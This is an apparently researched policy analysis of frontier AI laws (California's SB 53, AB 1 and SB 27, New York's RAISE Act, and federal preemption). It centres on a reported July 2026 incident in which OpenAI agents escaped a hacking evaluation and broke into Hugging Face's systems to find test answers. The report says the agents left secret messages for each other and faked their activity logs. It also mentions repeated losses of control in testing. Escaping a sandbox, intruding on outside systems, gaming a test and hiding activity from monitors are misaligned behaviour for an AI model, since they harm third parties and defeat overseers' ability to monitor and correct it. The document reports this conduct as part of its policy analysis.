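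The two sides also disagreed about the model's capacity for long-range autonomy. OpenAI has no definitive way to measure this, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That makes OpenAI's confidence harder to accept on trust, though it doesn't prove the new model crossed OpenAI's threshold, because a model can lead a benchmark and still fail at very long tasks.

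Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He had a point, since OpenAI could have amended its framework openly and explained why. Instead it interpreted an unclear rule in its own favour at release. The audit requirement that Wiener dropped from SB 53 would have made auditors flag such wording, but only from 2030.

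A spokesperson for the attorney general told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nolan wrote that fines could run into the millions. The maximum is $1 million per violation, so a total that high would require several violations.

The episode offers some support for disclosure. A small watchdog group could make a specific accusation because OpenAI had published both its promise and its account of the release. But nobody outside the company could settle the matter, because the internal test results stayed private. Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted in November 2025 that enforcement would have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

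### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced. Agents running on those models escaped the test environment, reached the open internet and, without human direction, spent several days breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and data. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for the August hearing, dates OpenAI's public disclosure to 21 July. Hugging Face had by then detected, stopped and announced the intrusion.

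In late August the research nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published an outside investigation. According to the local news site Mission Local, METR reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 700 agents took part in the attack. John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, told legislators that the company had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data. Nobody is known to have been hurt.

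OpenAI's disclosure led to others. Kyla Guru, who manages policy on cyber threats at Anthropic, said her company then went through about 140,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. Meta also disclosed an incident. Snow acknowledged at the hearing that the state had learned of these events from voluntary public disclosures, not from reports required by law.

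### Did any of SB 53's four categories apply?

Snow said OpenAI's incident "did not meet the threshold" but did not explain how the law's definition applied to it. A spokesperson for Cal OES later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Three of the four categories in the definition clearly did not apply, but whether the fourth did is debatable.

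#### Access to model weights

A developer must report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft of the weights, if it results in death or bodily injury. The agents were looking for test answers, and there were no known injuries. Hugging Face stores the weights of many models, but even theft of those weights would not have been reportable under this rule unless it had led to death or injury.

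#### Harm from a catastrophic risk

The break-in was the right kind of event for this category, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. But nothing published about it suggests harm anywhere near the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

#### Loss of control

Most people would say that OpenAI lost control of its agents, but Lindsay told the hearing that "loss of control" has both technical and legal meanings and that OpenAI could not classify the incident until it had finished investigating. The classification does not affect OpenAI's reporting duty under SB 53, because a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury.

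Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that a loss of control would have to be reported only if it was reasonably likely to kill or seriously injure 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. That is roughly the test for a catastrophic risk. It makes the reporting rule sound even narrower than it is, because one injured person would have been enough to require a report.

#### Deception of the developer

A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. Agents that fake their own activity logs seem to fit that description, but two further conditions make this uncertain.

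The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to bring it out. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described the reporting rules as covering only incidents outside an evaluation. Both descriptions are too broad, because the exclusion applies only to this category of incident. OpenAI also designed its test to measure hacking ability, not to see whether models would deceive the company. OpenAI could argue that a hacking test with reduced safeguards encourages a model to get around all kinds of controls.

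The deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk. There is a strong argument that it did, because hundreds of agents had cooperated, hidden some of the evidence and attacked a real company. But the agents were only trying to pass a test, and Hugging Face's analysis found that most skilled hackers could have used the same techniques, though more slowly. The developer makes this judgement first, and it has an obvious reason to decide that it need not report itself.

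Cal OES may not have fully considered this category. Snow testified about two weeks before the outside investigators published their findings on the faked logs. The Assembly's background paper described reportable incidents as those that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It left out deception, and neither Bauer-Kahan nor Snow raised it in their exchange. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty for a missing report, and a court would decide what the law means, so Cal OES's view is not final.

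Even if a report had been required, it would have gone to Cal OES in confidence, so the public would not have seen it. OpenAI's regular summaries of the risks from internal use may have covered the danger of agents escaping, but they are also confidential.

### Would another version have required a report?

Advocates and legislators had considered several other reporting rules between 2024 and 2026. Most of them would probably have covered the break-in.

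| Text | Would OpenAI have had to report? | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Probably | Whether the break-in demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, and whether the models cost enough to be covered |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Probably | Much the same questions |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Probably | Whether the test counted as one designed to provoke deception, and whether the break-in damaged property |
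| RAISE Act as amended | Probably not | Whether the deception rule applied, as under SB 53 |

The deception rule in the July 2025 draft of SB 53 did not require proof of a materially increased catastrophic risk, so the faked logs might have fallen under it. The draft also covered a loss of control that caused property damage. Hugging Face had to repair and secure its systems, but a court might not count that as property damage.

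The draft would probably also have produced a warning months earlier, because it required developers to report when a model first reached one of their own danger thresholds. GPT-5.3-Codex reached one in February. OpenAI announced this itself, so the report would have given the state little new information, but it would have notified Cal OES that OpenAI's models had become capable of dangerous hacking.

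SB 1047 defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in one of several ways, including a model acting on its own in a way no user had asked for and a critical failure of the developer's controls. Both describe the break-in well. Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that he believed it would have covered the break-in. He has an interest in saying so, but the text supports him. The main doubt is whether breaking into one company demonstrably increased the risk of mass casualties or of $500 million in damage. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act used a very similar definition.

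Under these rules, the state would not necessarily have learned of the break-in much sooner than the public did. Both SB 1047 and the June text allowed 72 hours for reporting, and according to OpenAI, it discovered its agents' role only after Hugging Face contacted it. Snow said OpenAI had detected similar behaviour in the weeks before the attack, and Mission Local reported that the company had noticed irregular activity in May. A rule covering near misses could have made a bigger difference by alerting the state to those signs while there was still time to ask about them.

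The amended RAISE Act would have added little even if in force. It uses SB 53's four categories of safety incident, so its shorter reporting deadline would have mattered only if one of them applied.

### What legislators and companies said in August

The 10 August hearing had been scheduled before the break-in became public. Jacqui Irwin, who chairs the Assembly's cybersecurity committee, ran it jointly with Bauer-Kahan. Bauer-Kahan said SB 53 left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn about a serious cyberattack. She thought the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more useful than anything the law would produce. Snow said his office was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with the Legislature if they needed to change.

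Guru suggested that legislators consider whether the computing threshold was still right, because one of the models in Anthropic's three incidents was not a frontier model.

Lindsay said OpenAI supported laws that require developers to publish safety frameworks, assess risks before release, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The company's leaders have since called publicly for a stronger SB 53, Mission Local reported. This is a considerable change from 2025, when OpenAI tried to narrow the bill. Its significance depends on which proposed amendments the company supports.

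On 4 September, Wiener and Bores also joined Daniel Didech, a state representative from Illinois, in asking AI companies to set up a safety pact among themselves, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They called the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all". Wiener and Bores wrote the two main state laws, so their request for voluntary commitments suggests that they did not think those laws gave the states enough power to respond.

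### The attorney general's investigation and lawsuit

On 3 August, the attorneys general of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI about the break-in (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, then opened a formal investigation, and at the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

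Bonta sued on 16 November in San Francisco. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta says OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped, and that it misled the public about its safeguards. He also accuses the company of thwarting his investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications.

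During the state's investigation, OpenAI allegedly admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report any of these incidents only if someone was hurt or the deception rule applied.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

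The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisance (conduct that harms the community at large), but not SB 53. Bonta accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public. SB 53 forbids breaking policies that are part of the company's framework and making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state could still rely on SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law lets it challenge business practices that break other laws.

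Bonta had practical reasons to prefer the older laws. They let him ask a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines. They also don't require him to show that any particular failure breached the framework. The choice suggests that California could have brought much the same case without SB 53, although the company's published safety documents may be useful evidence.

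### Carnegie's study of SB 53

On 10 November the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify*, a long study by Ziosi and colleagues (2026) of how California should carry out SB 53. They called the law "a critical first step" and wrote that once-hypothetical risks, such as unauthorised access to outside databases, had become serious and documented. But they concluded that California still needs to strengthen outside evaluation of AI models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research.

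They also listed choices the state has to make early, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. SB 53's basic terms were evidently still unsettled ten months after it took effect.

The study describes the "trust but verify" approach as empowering government bodies to check what companies claim, but the signed law gives the state little means of doing so. Bonta's dispute with OpenAI over the company's subpoena responses shows how slow verification can be when it depends on an investigation after the event.

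Several contributors had reason to favor SB 53. Scott Singer, the lead writer, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar both worked on the 2025 report behind the bill. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who sat on the study's advisory group, now works at OpenAI, and another contributor has moved to Cal OES. Their view that California needs better incident reporting carries extra weight because they are criticizing a law they helped inspire.

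### Was the 2024 veto a mistake?

After the break-in, several people who had worked on SB 1047 or similar bills said Newsom should have signed it. Wiener told Mission Local that his side had been dismissed as alarmists and that "we were right, and the critics were wrong". Bores said that in national security "you don't wait for an attack" before deciding how to respond. Calvin argued that SB 1047 would have let the state start on mandatory audits and required companies to do more to prevent a loss of control. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

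Wiener had been more positive about SB 53 in July, when he told KQED that he still considered it a strong law and had worked hard to write one Newsom would sign. The two statements are compatible, since a compromise can be worthwhile but worse than the original. He was also running for Congress at the time and had an interest in being proved right.

The break-in discredits the claim that AI systems acting outside human control were science fiction. It is weaker evidence on whether SB 1047 would have prevented it. The bill's ban on using an unreasonably dangerous model had an exception for training and evaluation, and OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation. Other parts of the bill might have helped, including the duties to secure a model before training it and to be able to shut it down. Whether they would have been enough depends on how OpenAI would have carried them out.

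The argument about audits is stronger. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate, but limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, even though it had noticed problems in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards worked or how well it had responded. An auditor under SB 1047 would have had a legal right to unredacted documents. But the first yearly audit would have covered 2026, so it might not have been finished before July.

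Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, said that the criticism ignored SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But only the Legislature can update the law's scope, because Wiener's amendments, which Newsom's office helped to shape, removed the attorney general's power to do so. Newsom himself had earlier said that the bill "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

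Most of the eight members of Congress who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 declined to comment to Mission Local or did not respond. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret asking for the veto. Khanna said the federal government was the better regulator and called for an AI Safety Institute to oversee reinforcement learning, the training method he blamed for the incident.

A federal agency could well do this job better than California, but that does not explain why the state should have waited for one. The United States still had no comprehensive AI law when Bonta sued. The eight members also based much of their argument in 2024 on the lack of evidence for the risks, which is a much weaker argument now.

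### New York prepares to enforce the RAISE Act

DIGIT's registration portal, where large developers file their disclosure statements, opened on 10 November, about seven weeks before the RAISE Act takes effect. New York will know from these statements which companies consider themselves covered, information that California's officials did not have for SB 53 in August.

On 17 November New York's attorney general announced an AI unit. The attorney general, not DIGIT, will seek the RAISE Act's larger fines. The office will have to judge whether a company's framework is detailed enough to comply, and specialist staff could help it do so.

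DIGIT's most important decision may be whether to use its rulemaking power to require developers to report when a model escapes from testing without hurting anybody. California would need a new law to require this.

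## Stronger bills, other states and the federal challenge, 2026

By December 2026 a third state had passed a frontier AI law, and California legislators had introduced a bill to add outside evaluators, faster incident reports and emergency powers to SB 53. So far, SB 53 and the RAISE Act look more like a base for further regulation than a limit on it. The strongest threat to further state regulation comes from the federal government. Congress could adopt rules like SB 53's nationwide and bar the states from going further, and President Trump has ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws.

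### Illinois

Illinois's law, SB 315, shows that the disclosure model can spread beyond California and New York, where safety advocates first won it. According to AEI, all three states' laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI does not list independent audits, the most important provision that Wiener dropped from SB 53, so on its description Illinois is better evidence that other states will copy the model than that they will go beyond it.

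AEI generally prefers light regulation, but it called mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Such support from people who would resist stricter rules helps explain why disclosure laws pass. But AEI's reasoning also counts against much of what California legislators proposed in December, because it is more prescriptive.

### Audits return to the agenda in California

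California legislators took up outside assessment of AI systems again in 2026. In June, *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills* (Webster, 2026) reported on two bills to set standards for independent, third-party assessments. Newsom had signed bills on independent audits by mid-September, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

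These laws probably prepared for audits without requiring them of frontier developers. Three weeks later, Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, still described mandatory audits as something California wanted and wrote that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls. Even so, standards for auditors would weaken the main argument against the audits in SB 53, that the field was too young to have standards.

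### AB 1, the ASSURE Act

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on 7 December, the first day of the new legislative session. She chairs the Assembly privacy committee, which added the audits to SB 53 in July 2025. AB 1 would amend SB 53 and rename it the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act. No committee had yet heard the bill.

The table compares the ASSURE Act with two versions of SB 53. Most of the last column comes from *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a summary on Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's official website. The computing threshold comes from Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), a commentary on the bill's text.

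| Subject | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53 as signed | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Yearly audit from 2030, by an auditor the developer hires | None | Evaluators whom the state assigns to work inside large developers |
| Test for the full duties | Revenue over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million | Over $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
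| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property damage | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Reportable in cases like those of summer 2026 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline when lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 1 hour |
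| Emergency orders | None | None | Cal OES could issue them |

#### Evaluators inside the companies

AB 1 would bring back outside checks in a stronger form than the one Wiener dropped. Under the July 2025 draft, a developer would have chosen and paid its own auditor, giving the auditor some reason to please it. AB 1 would instead have the state pick the evaluators, who would be present while the company developed and tested its models. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations its own inspectors at each American nuclear power plant.

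In the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI decided which 18 days of activity the researchers could examine and which questions they would not pursue. A state evaluator would not need the company's invitation and might have seen the irregular activity that OpenAI noticed in May.

The objections to audits also apply to embedded evaluators, and some apply more strongly. The state would have to recruit people who understand frontier models, and the companies pay such people very well. Evaluators would also see trade secrets and unreleased models every day. In 2025 trade groups worried that hackers would steal even summaries of risk assessments from Cal OES, so they will probably oppose giving evaluators this access.

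#### Which companies it would cover

AB 1's new test for a large developer would close a gap in SB 53 that critics of every kind had found. Under SB 53, a startup that spends $300 million of its investors' money each year on training frontier models but sells nothing has only the lighter duties and faces no fine for ignoring them. AB 1 would give it the full duties. In October 2025, days after Newsom signed SB 53, Dean Ball had proposed a test based on research spending.

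The change would also exempt some companies from the full duties. A large retailer that trained one frontier model on a research budget of $60 million a year would have those duties under SB 53 but not under AB 1. The drawback of the new test is that a company has more room to argue about which of its spending counts as frontier AI research than about its revenue, which is a standard figure in its accounts.

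Lowering the computing threshold to 10^25 operations would bring in many more models. The 10,000 chips that would need about four months to reach SB 53's threshold would reach the new one in about 12 days. Outside estimates put the training compute for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model above the same 10^25 threshold poses systemic risk.

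The low threshold partly answers Newsom's 2024 objection that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. One of the models in Anthropic's incidents last summer was not a frontier model under SB 53 but might be one under AB 1. But the low threshold also gives smaller companies and open-source developers a reason to oppose the bill, even though the strongest requirements would not apply to most of them.

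#### Incidents and emergencies

Bauer-Kahan wrote that it was unclear whether any of the past year's incidents had met SB 53's reporting threshold, and that most of what the public knew about them came from companies' voluntary disclosures. AB 1 would restore some of the early warning that the 2025 amendments removed, since a loss of control would have to be reported to the state even if it hurt no one. The 24-hour deadline is shorter than in any earlier version of either state's law, including SB 1047's 72 hours.

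The California Chamber of Commerce asked in 2025 for more time to investigate incidents before reporting them, and it will have a better case against a 24-hour deadline than it had against a 15-day one. OpenAI, for instance, was still trying to classify its incident at a hearing nearly three weeks after announcing it. Early reports will often be incomplete or wrong, which is tolerable if officials treat them as alerts and let companies correct them.

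AB 1 would also let Cal OES issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to make a company disclose information about one. No version of SB 53 gave the state this power. In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation had listed the lack of any emergency response among SB 53's faults. The nearest precedent is SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

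Cal OES may not be ready for the job, since in August it was still writing its procedures for extreme AI events. According to Mowshowitz, AB 1 has a section on a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, which might supply some of the missing expertise. An order to halt a model could cost a company a great deal within days, so the bill's rules on when Cal OES may act and how quickly a company can appeal are likely to be among the most contested.

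#### Duties before release, and what is still missing

The new bill would require developers to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk both before using them internally and before releasing them. Under SB 53, developers mostly describe their own approach to such assessments. The new bill would also count recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, as a catastrophic risk. In a summary of the bill, Bauer-Kahan also promises stronger whistleblower protection, but does not specify whether contractors would regain theirs.

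Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, wrote that SB 53's backers had traded away liability, among other things. Bauer-Kahan's summary of AB 1 does not mention liability. White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is supporting a separate bill on developers' liability. Keeping liability separate from AB 1 may be shrewd, because it drew some of the fiercest opposition to SB 1047 and could have endangered the rest of AB 1.

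#### Who supports it

Encode and the Secure AI Project are sponsoring AB 1, as they did SB 53. SB 53's third sponsor, Economic Security California Action, is not on Bauer-Kahan's list of sponsors. The group's priority in 2025 was CalCompute, which her summary of AB 1 does not mention, so the group may have less at stake this time.

The state's Department of Justice, which Bonta leads, is also a sponsor. Mowshowitz relayed a comment from Encode's Nathan Calvin that the attorney general sponsors only a handful of bills a year. Bonta is suing OpenAI over the break-in and would have to enforce the new law, so he can speak from experience about what SB 53 lacks. In 2025, by contrast, Wiener's cuts included the attorney general's powers.

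Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly, is a co-author of the bill. The Speaker appoints the chairs of the Assembly's committees, including the appropriations committee, where SB 53 probably lost its audit requirement. His support should make it harder for opponents to weaken the bill there without a public argument.

Several employees of AI companies, speaking for themselves, also welcomed the bill. Mowshowitz named Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao of OpenAI, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who hoped that Google would support it. OpenAI's leaders have called for a stronger SB 53, but the company could still object to state evaluators in its offices.

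Newsom's term ends in early January, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, would decide whether to sign AB 1. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reported that both men had expressed support for new AI measures, though that does not commit Becerra to signing this one. The bill must also get through the legislative process that narrowed SB 53.

### SB 27 and the more restrictive bills

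SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would go much further by limiting how fast companies can develop AI. Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator from Menlo Park, introduced it on the same day. Frontier developers would have to publish monthly reports on their models and on how they split their computing power between safety research and making models more capable. Independent evaluators would verify the reports.

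The bill would also cap the share of computing power a company could devote to AI systems that improve AI. Cal OES could restrict model releases and make companies do more research on the models' risks, White reported. Mowshowitz added that companies would have to wait before using a new model for their own AI research, and that the state could eventually set absolute limits on capabilities.

A company limited to a fixed share of its computing for such research could still do twice as much by doubling its total. An OpenAI employee who writes under the name Roon thought AB 1 seemed good but worried about using such fractions at all. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, supported the bill because he thought competition kept companies from adopting basic safety practices on their own.

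Encode is backing SB 27 and AB 1, and Bonta's department is sponsoring both. Encode accepted SB 53, a disclosure law, in 2025, and 14 months later it is asking for limits on AI development. This suggests Encode treated SB 53 as a first step, whatever it told legislators in its letters at the time. SB 27 may also help AB 1 by making it look moderate.

SB 11, introduced the same day, would impose an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) described a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and plans for shutting down unsafe systems. Focal News counted more than a dozen AI bills in all, including one with criminal penalties for developers whose models escape human control. Most bills introduced in December never become law, and the number is mainly a sign of how much attention the subject now gets.

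### Did SB 53 make the new bills possible?

AB 1 amends SB 53, so Bauer-Kahan could use the state's existing requirement for a published framework, its reporting channel and its definition of catastrophic risk. Legislators can also debate specific changes, such as a 24-hour deadline instead of a 15-day one, which is easier than debating whether to regulate frontier AI at all.

Bauer-Kahan's case for strengthening SB 53 through AB 1 rests partly on doubt about whether the law required a report on the Hugging Face break-in. Reporters who studied New York's chapter amendments had warned that once part of a bill becomes law, it is hard to build enthusiasm for the part that was dropped, but that has not happened in California.

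But the break-in probably did more than SB 53 to produce these bills. Even without an existing law, legislators would have reacted to hundreds of AI agents attacking a company, and they might have started from SB 1047. The Newsom administration also published a report on AI safety in November, and Mowshowitz writes that both bills implement its recommendations and in places go further. He thinks SB 27 would have been politically unthinkable a year earlier. The evidence that SB 53 did not block stronger proposals is therefore better than the evidence that it caused them.

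### SB 53 as a national ceiling

A federal AI law could set a minimum standard and leave the states free to demand more, as the federal minimum wage does, or it could set a standard and forbid the states to add to it. People in this debate usually use "preemption" to mean the second kind. SB 53 would make a convenient model for such a law, because Newsom signed it, Anthropic endorsed it and OpenAI described it as a path towards harmonisation with federal rules. Ball proposed a law of this kind in October 2025.

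Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposes using SB 53 in this way, argued that the law is acceptable in California partly because the Legislature can easily change it. California passes hundreds of bills a year, whereas updating a federal statute can take years even when people generally agree it needs updating. The group wanted any federal version to let an agency adjust which models and developers the law covers and what they must report. It warned that Congress could otherwise lock in a standard that cannot keep up with the technology.

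The December bills are good evidence for this argument. Within 15 months of the signing, California legislators were proposing to change SB 53's computing threshold, revenue test, list of incidents and deadlines. If Congress had adopted the 2025 text as a ceiling, the legislators could not have made any of these changes. The best reply is that a company should not have to follow 50 different versions of the same rule, and that a federal agency could hire experts most states cannot afford. These are reasons for a federal law, but not for one that freezes the terms of a state compromise.

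MultiState (2025) suggested that states could strengthen their laws against a federal challenge by coordinating. When California, New York and Illinois require much the same things, it is harder to complain about a patchwork of state laws. If California adopted AB 1 and the other two states did not follow, companies would again face three different deadlines or definitions, and would have a stronger case for a single national rule. The other states might follow, since Ziosi and colleagues expect California's choices to have effects across the country, but New York took six months and a hard negotiation to match SB 53.

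In December 2026, Congress did not appear close to passing a federal AI law. White described it as seemingly unable to agree on rules that balance safety and innovation. Bonta cited that inaction as a reason for California to move quickly.

### Trump's executive order

President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. He wanted a single, "minimally burdensome" national policy. The order cannot repeal or suspend state laws, because only Congress, a court, or an agency using power that Congress has given it can override them. But a president can direct federal agencies, so the order relies on several indirect routes.

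- The Justice Department had to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the state laws it considered onerous, including any that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution.
- States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money, and agencies had to consider similar conditions on other grants.
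- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.
- White House advisers had to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

Disclosure laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act are plausible targets, although the only state law the order criticised directly was Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. In court, the government could argue that a state is regulating business across the whole country. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, upheld a California law on how farmers raise pigs, even though most of those farmers were in other states.

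Free speech is probably a better argument. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content, because it forced them to speak on controversial subjects. A developer could make the same objection to having to publish its views on catastrophic risk. California would answer that SB 53 makes companies disclose facts about a product's safety, as states have long done.

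The Federal Communications Commission's route looks weak because Congress gave the agency power over communications networks, not AI models. The threat to grants is more practical because it can pressure a state without a court ruling on its AI law. It would work best on a state with little money and little attachment to its AI law, unlike California or New York.

A year after the order, neither law had been displaced. SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order, and White reported that in December 2026 Bonta's office was still monitoring whether developers complied with it. Hochul signed the RAISE Act after the order was issued and signed its amendment the following March. New York opened its registration portal for developers in November. The order did not stop California legislators from proposing more bills. It may have made some legislators elsewhere more cautious, but that would be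 hard to detect.

### The authors' campaigns for Congress

Both laws' authors ran for Congress in 2026. Bores lost the Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Wiener ran in San Francisco for the seat of Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047. He was still campaigning in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Neither race is much evidence of public support for AI safety laws. Bores lost to a co-sponsor of the RAISE Act, so Democratic voters were choosing between two of its supporters. In San Francisco, Wiener had a long record on housing and other local issues, and many people probably voted for or against him because of it.

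The Manhattan race is better evidence of what a legislator risks by writing such a law. The super PAC Leading the Future showed that it would spend heavily against a legislator who did, which might frighten a politician without Bores's fundraising or sympathetic electorate. Bauer-Kahan, Becker and the Speaker of California's Assembly still put their names to stronger bills six months later.
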